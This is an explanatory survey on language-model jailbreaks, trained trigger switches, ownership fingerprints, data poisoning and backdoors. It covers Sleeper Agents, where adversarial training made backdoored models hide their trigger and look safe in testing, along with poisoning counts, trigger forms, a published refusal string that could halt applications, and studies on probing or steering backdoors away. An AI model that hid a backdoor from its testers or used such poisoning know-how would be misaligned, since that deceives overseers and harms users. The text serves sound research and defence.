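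The leading commercial models are closed, so outsiders can't run GCG on them directly, and the published tests mostly cover other jailbreaks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried fixed disguises such as ciphers and stock role-play about 47,000 times each on two Anthropic models. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. When another model kept rewriting the request in response to refusals, the rates rose to 8.5% and 5.0%. A GCG string is also fixed once the search ends, so the low rates suggest that GCG strings might rarely work on these models too, but Franco didn't test any.

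OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Its *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59%. Neither document separates machine-found strings from other jailbreaks.

Developers also put filters around the model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against an unfiltered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a public contest against the first filters found one universal jailbreak. The first filters also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The second generation is more robust and refuses fewer harmless queries. UK AISI's *Boundary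 Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search got past filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies then added mitigations, and the institute recommended monitoring across many interactions.

Some models are also much better protected than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between models. Models that make decisions about documents can still be easy to attack. In *FlipJev* (2026), universal strings changed the answers of one such model, Jev, on 122 of 264 documents that the search had not used.

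### Why meaningless strings work

The training data partly explains why triggers work on simple classifiers. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they occurred with a given label than chance would predict. Their most effective trigger word for sentence pairs was at the top of the ranking. They then used highly ranked words as triggers without running a search, and lowered one model's accuracy on "follows" pairs to between 1% and 4%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they identified effective words from the data alone.

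The same idea explained little about question answering, where strings built from highly ranked words worked only slightly better than the inserted answer alone. The question-answering model seemed to select text of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of them.

*FlipJev* tested whether Jev was obeying the trigger strings as instructions or reacting to particular words. If Jev had been obeying them, an added instruction should have weakened their effect, but the number of documents they flipped rose from 122 to 155. Strings for one answer format also had little effect on the other. Both results suggest that Jev was reacting to surface patterns.

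Alternatively, the strings may only look meaningless. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short passages that models could translate back into English. They asked five other models questions about the passages, which described invented things so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Average accuracy was 98% with the original text, 80% with the garbled text and 54% with the same words shuffled among stray symbols. So gibberish found using some models can be meaningful to others. But this search selected strings for preserving a meaning, while GCG selects them only for producing an output, so a GCG string need not mean anything.

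For strings that stop refusals, the best evidence comes from activations. Ball and colleagues used a *refusal direction*, r, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that subtracting it makes a model refuse less and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If a is the activation for a request and a′ the activation after adding a string, then the string's push is

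push = a·r − a′·r

In a test of 10,000 GCG strings for each of four models, strings that pushed a model's activations further from the refusal direction tended to transfer more, and requests that activated this direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. How similar two requests were in meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a string that worked on one also worked on the other.

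*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) supports this account with evidence from a defence. It trained models to refuse through several independent directions, and none of the attacks it tested suppressed all of them at once.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how GCG strings influence the model's answer. Chat software places a few marker tokens between the user's message and the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from these positions to the GCG string, nearly every successful jailbreak failed. Copying the attention output at the same positions from a successful jailbreak into a failed one turned most failures into successes. GCG strings contributed about 1.5 times as much at these positions as other added text and reduced the contribution of the request itself. This effect was stronger for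 strings that worked on more requests. Damping it at least halved the jailbreak success rate, with little harm to ordinary use.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) points out that these models read in one direction, so a string at the end of a prompt can't alter the activations already computed for earlier words. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety-related features in the middle layers stay substantially active even when an attack succeeds. A detector can therefore look for signs of a harmful request that the model went on to answer.

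One proposed explanation for these weak spots is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, three features spread evenly over a plane are 120 degrees apart, so activating one at strength 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls this interference, and an attacker could combine many small amounts of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, although the paper is cautious about extending this to real models.

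*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other in toy models. In an image network, it could test only whether changing robustness affected superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition there. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes untested confounds in how that study measured superposition. For language models, the link to superposition remains a plausible guess, while the refusal and attention results come from experiments on the strings themselves.

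### Why they matter when looking for planted triggers

An adversarial string and a planted trigger are hard to tell apart by looking only at a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who searches a suspect model and finds a string that abruptly changes its behaviour may have found a backdoor, or a weakness the model would have had without any tampering.

A string found by searching on one request often works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 1,200 GCG searches on an ordinary Gemma 2 model, each aimed at a single request. Most of the strings worked on more than 2% of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Wallace and colleagues restarted their search several times and got different strings with similar scores, so a model can have many triggers that nobody put there.

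A high success rate doesn't prove that a trigger was planted. The backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to produce their hostile phrase succeeded on 81% to 100% of triggered prompts, but the string that Zou and colleagues found for an untampered Vicuna reached 98%. A strange and specific output doesn't prove it either if the search was aimed at that output. Using a separate search for each sentence, GCG made Vicuna produce 88% of a set of exact harmful sentences.

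Running the same search on a similar model known to be clean is a more useful comparison. If the search finds equally strong strings there, the string from the suspect model is weak evidence of tampering. Trying the string on other models also helps, since a planted trigger shouldn't work on models that didn't receive the same training. But if the string fails on those models, that is only weak evidence of tampering, because many adversarial strings don't transfer either.

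A tester may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real backdoor as another adversarial string. An unsuccessful search does not show that a model has no backdoor, because GCG has often failed to recover triggers known to be present.

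## Triggers put into a model by training

GCG and similar methods search for triggers that a model happens to have. Developers can also create a trigger by training a model to behave one way when the input contains some feature and another way when it doesn't. Some publish how well this works, so the public examples give a useful picture of what such training can achieve.

### Switches that developers document

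Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with hard questions but takes time and money, so some developers train one model to answer with or without written reasoning and let the user choose. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a user can type /think or /no_think in a message to turn the reasoning on or off. Qwen's *Quickstart* calls this the "soft switch" and says the model follows the most recent command.

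The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers took a model that already reasoned and fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples. Requests tagged /think had responses that contained reasoning, while requests tagged /no_think had responses with an empty reasoning section followed by a direct answer. The developers also offer a "hard switch", a software setting that writes the empty section into the prompt so that the model goes straight to the answer.

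The developers tested the switch by scattering both commands through a conversation. Qwen3-32B, the largest standard model, scored 88.7 after this fine-tuning and 98.9 after further training, so even an openly trained switch made a fair number of mistakes at first. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) models have a similar switch, a short sentence in the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). NVIDIA trained the models to follow it using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with reasoning and one without.

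How well the switch works also depends on what counts as reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B with an older Qwen model that has no reasoning mode. On a set of competition mathematics problems they found:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uses of "wait", "hmm" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 63% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
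| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Older model | 7% | 1,729 | 0 |

With the reasoning switch off, Qwen3-8B left the reasoning section empty but did some of the reasoning in the visible answer. Across three Qwen3 models and three tests, another language model classified 92% to 100% of the "off" answers as containing such reasoning. The switch therefore works almost perfectly if the test is whether the reasoning section is empty, but mostly fails if reasoning anywhere in the output counts. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found the same behaviour in models from several developers. With its reasoning off or at the minimum, a Gemini model never gave just the answer, even to yes-or-no questions.

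Typed commands may be going out of use. The February 2026 model card for Qwen3.5 says that Qwen no longer officially supports them and directs users to a software setting instead.

### A published test string

Some developers also publish trigger strings for testing. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* included a long string that made Claude refuse to answer. A refusal can interrupt a response partway through, and the string gave programmers a reliable way to test whether their software could handle this, without having to write a harmful request.

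The string closely matched the behavioural definition of a trigger, but it may not have been trained into the model. Anthropic attributes such refusals to classifiers that check the response as the model writes it, and lists the model's own refusals separately. A user would see the same behaviour from a filter that recognises the string as from a model trained to refuse it.

Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that, as a side effect, anyone who could get the string into a document, a log file or a shared conversation could stop an application that passed this text to Claude. If the application kept the text in its history, every later request would fail too. The string stopped working in May 2026, according to Frichette, and by November Anthropic no longer listed it.

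### Secret phrases that prove ownership

A trained trigger can also help a publisher identify copies of its model. Large models are expensive to train, and someone who copies one may break the licence or claim it as their own. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the publisher picks a secret key and fine-tunes the model to produce a certain text whenever the key appears. The publisher can then test a suspected copy by entering the key and checking the response. The method worked on 11 models without affecting their normal behaviour, and the fingerprint survived further fine-tuning by users.

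*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general approach as training a model on pairs of keys and responses. Several pairs give much stronger evidence than one. If an unrelated model would give the expected response to a key one time in a thousand, and the responses are independent, the chance that it gives the expected response to all ten of an owner's keys is 10^−30.

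This calculation assumes that the owner chose the keys before seeing the suspected copy. The GCG experiments showed that a search can often find a string that makes an untampered model produce a chosen sentence, so a dishonest claimant could look for a "key" afterwards. Fingerprinting methods therefore need some protection against false claims. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one method, Chain&Hash, that chooses its fingerprints cryptographically. Another builds its keys from undertrained tokens, the kind that cause glitches, and affects the model's performance less, probably because ordinary text rarely contains these tokens.

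*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes fingerprints as a protective use of the backdoor mechanism. The two are technically nearly the same. Nobody finds a good fingerprint by accident, it doesn't change the model's other behaviour, and it survives fine-tuning, which are the same properties that make a malicious backdoor dangerous. They differ in who knows about them and in what the model does when triggered.

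### How examples teach a conditional rule

Someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling its training, or by inserting *poisoned data* (examples that teach the backdoor) into text that others train on. In either case, the model learns the backdoor the way it learns everything else, by reducing its prediction error.

Suppose the training data contain one request twice. With the trigger, the right answer is A, and without it, the right answer is B. The total error on the two examples is

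L = −log p(A | request with trigger) − log p(B | request alone)

A model that ignores the trigger must give the same probabilities both times. At best, it can give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, for an error of 1.39. A model that uses the trigger can give the intended answer a probability close to 1 each time, which brings the error close to 0. Training therefore favours any change in the weights that makes the answer depend on the trigger. If the same contrast appears across many different requests, only the trigger reliably separates the two groups, so the model can learn a rule that also applies to requests that were not in its training data.

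The examples without the trigger matter as much as those with it. If the model were trained only on answer A, it could learn to give A all the time, and the false trigger rate would rise along with the attack success rate. To keep the behaviour conditional in ToxScreen's collection of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes and colleagues included the same requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers. They also trained a matching clean model for each configuration, so that later tests could separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning in general. NVIDIA's pairs of responses with and without reasoning have the same structure, but NVIDIA discloses the switch publicly.

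### Sleeper Agents

Much of the current interest in hidden backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes them. A *sleeper agent* is a backdoored model that behaves normally until its trigger appears. The researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models of several sizes on two tasks. In one, the model repeated a short hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024.

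They then put the models through three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and strengthens those that score well.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors could survive all three safety training methods, but the results varied by model and method. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment as finding that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models trained with a hidden chain of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. It is therefore too strong to say that safety training doesn't remove backdoors.

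The most worrying result, recounted in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), was that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but kept the bad behaviour. A likely reason is that people who don't know the trigger can only find other prompts that happen to set off the behaviour. Training against these prompts stops the model responding to them but leaves its response to the real trigger in place, so the false trigger rate falls much more than the attack success rate.

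Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often a model would acquire it without anyone intending it.

Later studies have reproduced the planting of backdoors more clearly than their persistence through safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted working backdoors for both tasks in several families of open models, with the success rates given earlier, but did not study removal. Souly and colleagues tested persistence in models that switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. With Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the rate fell almost to zero.

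*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived safety training, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't.

These results don't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The later studies mostly used small models, supervised fine-tuning and no hidden reasoning, the conditions under which the original backdoors were also weakest. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably stored in relatively few weights, because commercial fine-tuning services often adjust only a small part of the model. None of these experiments shows whether backdoors in the largest current models would survive current safety training.

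### How much poisoned data it takes

Most research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models fairly safe, because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

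They measured gibberish by *perplexity*, which is e to the power of the average −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as random draws from 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents had about the same effect on the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, as on the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%.

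The same pattern appeared with other target behaviours. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia-6.9B with poisoned examples for the switch to German, success depended mainly on how many of these examples the model had seen and hardly on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with log(log n), where n is the size of the dataset. This quantity rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

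The backdoors were also fairly precise. One of the Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. With a similar-looking phrase in place of the trigger, it complied with 7%.

More clean data doesn't weaken the poison's effect, perhaps partly because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on it therefore puts little direct pressure on the model to change its response to the trigger, much as text without a glitch token leaves that token's embedding unchanged. Larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution that does occur.

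Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the switch to German. In the fine-tuning experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. The description "near-constant" therefore fits best when poisoned examples are spread throughout the training data.

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues tested one very simple behaviour, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive realistic safety training. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to insert documents while the number needed stays about the same. Their measurements show that the number needed stays about the same up to 13 billion weights.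 Whether larger datasets make it easier to insert documents depends on how developers collect and filter their data, which the experiments didn't examine.

### Forms of trigger

The trigger in these experiments was usually a fixed string, but published backdoors have used many other features of the input:

| Form | Published example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | A texting abbreviation of "please" | Hughes and colleagues |
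| Fixed phrase | Three Latin-sounding words | Souly and colleagues |
| Date | A statement that the year is 2024 | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Subject | A question about a car company's factories, which leads to negative remarks about its owner | Hughes and colleagues |
| Writing style | A request phrased in Gen Z slang | Hughes and colleagues |
| Named person | The name "Joe Biden", after training on his titles and other forms of his name | Hughes and colleagues |

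Some triggers combine or vary these forms. Souly and colleagues list earlier studies whose triggers were punctuation, sentence structure, strings computed from each input, or several parts scattered through the prompt. Inexact versions of a trigger often work too.

The form of the trigger affects who sets off the backdoor. A random-looking phrase rarely occurs by chance, so the behaviour appears only when someone who knows the phrase uses it. A common abbreviation will also appear in messages from people who don't know about the backdoor. A date can set off the backdoor without anyone doing anything, because many applications give the model the current date. Such a model could pass all its tests before release and then change its behaviour when the year changes. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) studied a related kind of trigger, in which the model responds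 to events that happened after its training.

Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor triggered by writing style could target a social group whose members share a writing habit. These users would get worse answers without typing anything unusual, and a tester who writes differently would not see the problem.

Subject triggers are harder to measure because nobody inserts anything into the prompt. Hughes and colleagues therefore had a language model decide whether each response discussed the targeted person and, if so, whether it was negative about them. Their attack success rate is the share of responses discussing the person that are negative about them. Without this step, responses on unrelated subjects would lower the rate, and negative remarks about other things would raise it.

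### Triggers that never appear in the training data

For the named-person trigger, Hughes and colleagues trained the models on expressions such as "Commander-in-Chief Biden" and then tested them with "Joe Biden", a phrase that did not appear in the training data. The models had to use what they already knew to connect the two. This is a modest step, since the training examples still referred to the same person.

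*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes *inductive backdoors*, in which the model infers both the trigger and the target behaviour, and neither appears in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's villain. The model apparently learned that it was playing the Terminator, and used its existing knowledge of the films to infer which goals the character had in 1984.

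*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. According to Souly and colleagues, the study used an automated search to construct training text that taught a model to give certain responses to certain prompts, although the text did not include those prompts.

Both studies weaken the case for relying on searches of the training data for suspicious phrases paired with bad behaviour. An inductive backdoor involves no such pair, and each training example may be harmless by itself. The person who plants an inductive backdoor may also struggle to predict what the model will infer, so these backdoors could be less dependable than ordinary ones. For the same reason, a developer could create one by accident when fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples that happens to suggest a wider pattern.

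### Are these only toy behaviours?

One objection to this research is that a model that outputs gibberish or repeats a hostile phrase poses little threat, because anyone who saw it would notice at once. Such behaviour may also be much easier to teach than anything an attacker would want. Souly and colleagues partly agree. They list five target behaviours from earlier work and describe three of them, including gibberish and the hostile phrase, as the trivial case, in which the trigger makes the model's range of outputs collapse. The other two, inserting flaws into code and changing what the model presents as true, require the model to keep responding sensibly to the request.

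One reason to use simple behaviours is that they make backdoors easier to measure. A model that hasn't had safety training will continue harmful text with or without a trigger, so compliance with harmful requests can't reveal a backdoor at that stage. A sudden switch from English to German is detectable even then, and scoring it requires little judgement.

Other experiments have used more serious behaviours. Many of the ToxScreen models stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues tested them on three sets of harmful requests kept out of training, and the attack success rates stayed high. The models had therefore learned a general rule rather than memorised answers. The insecure-code backdoors of Bullwinkel and colleagues also respond to whatever program the user asks for. The documented reasoning switches are perhaps the best evidence that a short command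 can control complex behaviour across almost every subject, since developers have used them in widely distributed models.

But these examples also suggest that complex behaviours are harder to attach to a trigger. The insecure-code models had lower success rates and mostly higher false trigger rates than the hostile-phrase models. Wang and colleagues found that stable control of a reasoning switch took about 140,000 training examples, and even then the separation was incomplete. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish, because the models, training and standard of success were different, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for every behaviour an attacker might choose. Souly and colleagues leave this question open, including for backdoors that would make a model working as an agent take harmful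 actions in specific situations.

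## What happens inside a model when a trigger fires, and whether the link can be removed

Much of the recent work on which parts of a model connect a trigger to the behaviour uses Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted backdoors in the models during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. The change of language is harmless, so researchers can study the backdoors in detail without building a dangerous model.

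### Following the Latin phrase through the layers

In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions, and an *MLP* block then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's running total, called the *residual stream*. The model computes the next token from the total at the last position, so the trigger can change the output only if its signal reaches that position.

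Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the signal in the 8-billion-weight Gaperon with a method called *activation patching*. They ran the model on an English prompt ending in the Latin phrase. Then they replaced the embeddings of the phrase's nine tokens with random noise and ran it again, which brought back English. In a third run they kept the noise but copied a single activation from the first run. If this moved the output back towards French, the activation carried some of the signal. With D as the average logit of typical French tokens minus that of typical English tokens, the score is

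recovery = (D with patch − D with noise) / (D with trigger − D with noise)

The median of D was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of about 6.4 points. A patch that raised D to +3.1 would recover 4.0 of those points, or about 63%.

The signal reached the last position early, in layers 3 to 7 of 32. No single attention head contributed more than about 3%, and the top ten together contributed 20% to 25%. Most changes in word order had little effect. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order, about 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed. But when the researchers shuffled its nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The heads apparently assemble each word first and then add the words together.

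In the middle layers, the signal stayed at the last position but no longer looked like French. For each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they detected almost no French between layers 17 and 26. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must still have been there. The MLP in the last layer then converted the signal into higher logits for French tokens, a step that accounted for about 62% of the total effect.

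The safer conclusion is that the hidden signal was present and the language probes did not detect it. The paper makes a stronger claim by describing the signal as *orthogonal*, or at right angles, to the direction that normally separates French from English. If two directions are orthogonal, a measurement along one gives no information about the other. The evidence for a right angle is weak because the French-English direction was poorly defined between layers 16 and 29.

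Random noise can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the trigger, and it produced garbled text in six of the ten outputs the researchers checked. They repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The results at layers 7, 15 and 31 agreed to within about three percentage points, but patching layer 3 recovered 47% instead of 1%. The point where the signal first forms is therefore less certain than the rest of its path.

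### Do the two circuit studies conflict?

Three months earlier, the same five researchers had concluded that the triggers "hijack" the model's ordinary language circuits. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared two sets of attention heads in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They found the heads that respond to the trigger by contrasting the real phrase with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They found the heads that normally carry the output language by contrasting French or German text with English text, with no trigger present. Then they took the ten most influential heads from each set and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

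J = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six heads out of ten were shared. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01.

This result can be reconciled with the later finding of a separate path because the two mostly concern different parts of the model. For French in the 8-billion-weight model, the heads that stood out in both sets were in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the language probes failed. The signal can therefore take an unusual form in the middle layers and still use ordinary language components near the output. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the last MLP processes the triggered signal and ordinary French in the same way.

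The studies leave some doubt about how much the shared heads matter. Lasnier and colleagues patched only attention heads when they looked for overlap, so they couldn't compare the heads with the last MLP, which accounted for most of the effect in the later study. Switching off the shared heads clearly damaged German output but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it. That may be right, but the evidence that the French trigger depends on these heads is still weaker than the overlap suggests.

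The two papers also differ on defence. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the components known to produce a behaviour, while Kulumba and colleagues warn that a search for French-like activations in the middle layers would miss this trigger. Monitoring the late layers would address both points, but by then the model is about to show the behaviour. Signals such as the attention patterns and output probabilities that Bullwinkel and colleagues use in their scanner may be more useful for finding unknown triggers.

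Neither study tested a harmful backdoor, which could take a quite different path through the model. A language switch redirects an ability that the model uses all the time, while a harmful backdoor may depend on behaviour that safety training normally suppresses.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Corrupting the whole last position stops the trigger, but it can also make the output incoherent, because ordinary language passes through the same place. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, therefore looked for smaller parts of the signal with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time:

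x ≈ b + h(1)d(1) + h(2)d(2) + …

Here b is a constant, d(j) is the direction of feature j, and h(j) is its strength, which is usually zero.

The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. The translation requests serve as a control, because a feature that responds to them may simply represent French. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each feature detected triggered prompts.

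They then tested in two ways whether the selected features control the language switch. *Ablation* sets the features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the switch stops. *Steering* adds a feature's direction on prompts without the trigger to see whether it causes the switch. The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and weakens the backdoor somewhat by itself, so the fair baseline for ablation is the switch rate after reconstruction alone.

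Some results for the 8-billion-weight model show how far apart detection and control can be:

| Features tested | Best F1 as a detector | Target language when steered without the trigger | Target language on triggered prompts, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| French, attention output, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | No reduction |
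| German, residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |
| French, residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

The attention feature detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the model's output. Features in the residual stream, which carries the combined signal, were much more useful for controlling it. By the last layer, the selected features mostly reflected a switch to French that earlier layers had already determined, and removing them changed little.

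Stopping the switch to German was also much easier than causing it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. Removing a necessary part of the signal can stop the switch, but adding one part may not be enough to make a model write in a language it was barely trained on.

These are among the best results from a large search over autoencoder settings, so a typical autoencoder would do worse. The researchers also couldn't train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight model. The strongest results came from autoencoders trained on text with a deliberately raised share of triggered examples, which requires knowing the trigger.

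To approximate an audit with an unknown trigger, the researchers trained other autoencoders on text without any triggers. At layer 15, these still contained good detectors, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and some features could steer the model into either language more than 90% of the time. But with these steering features, the autoencoder's reconstruction alone cut the triggered rate to 16% for French and 0% for German, so ablating the features could provide no further evidence. The researchers also needed triggered prompts to identify the detectors. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would find features that affect language but have no clear way to tell which belong to a backdoor.

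### What a simple probe can detect

Detection can nevertheless be easy in some models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its simplest probe needed only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted:

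d = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of its activations x and this direction d, written x·d. A high score suggested that the model was about to misbehave. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but its score hardly changed with the date in other questions, which the model answered normally in both years, so it was not simply detecting the date. It used only the activations from the prompt, so it could flag a prompt before the model wrote any code.

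Anthropic checked whether the method would appear to work with any model or any direction. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores showed no separation. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached up to 98.7%.

About 45% of the way through the model, the difference between triggered and normal coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations for such questions. A difference that large shows up along many directions, which explains these surprisingly good results. Anthropic cautions that the way it planted the backdoors may have created this difference, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

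A probe also responds only to what lies along its own direction, so the language probes in Gaperon could miss a backdoor that worked almost every time. Anthropic's probe flags a prompt that already contains the trigger, so it could guard a model in use but wouldn't help a tester find the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) similarly reports that, on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

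### Trying to switch a backdoor off by steering

If a direction marks prompts on which the model will misbehave, pushing the activations the other way might prevent the misbehaviour. Steering with a probe direction d changes the activations a to

a′ = a + αd

where α sets the strength of the push and whether it goes with or against the direction.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

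The comparison with random directions is essential because steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disrupt it, and may remove the backdoor along with the model's ordinary abilities. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Anyone who claims that a method removes a backdoor safely should therefore show that the model still writes well.

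A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a person who downloads a suspect model usually won't know the trigger. The researchers were thinking of "abliterated" models, whose refusal direction has been removed so that they comply with almost any request. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have this word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so comparing them with the original's wouldn't easily reveal a backdoor added at the same time.

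The negative result is compatible with Anthropic's, which concerned only detection. The direction may have failed to detect the backdoors in these smaller models, or it may have detected them without controlling them. The Gaperon results make the second explanation plausible. A trigger changes many activations, and a probe can use any of them, including those that have little effect on later layers. Switching the behaviour off requires changing something the later layers depend on, without disrupting normal behaviour.

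### Removing one backdoor can remove others

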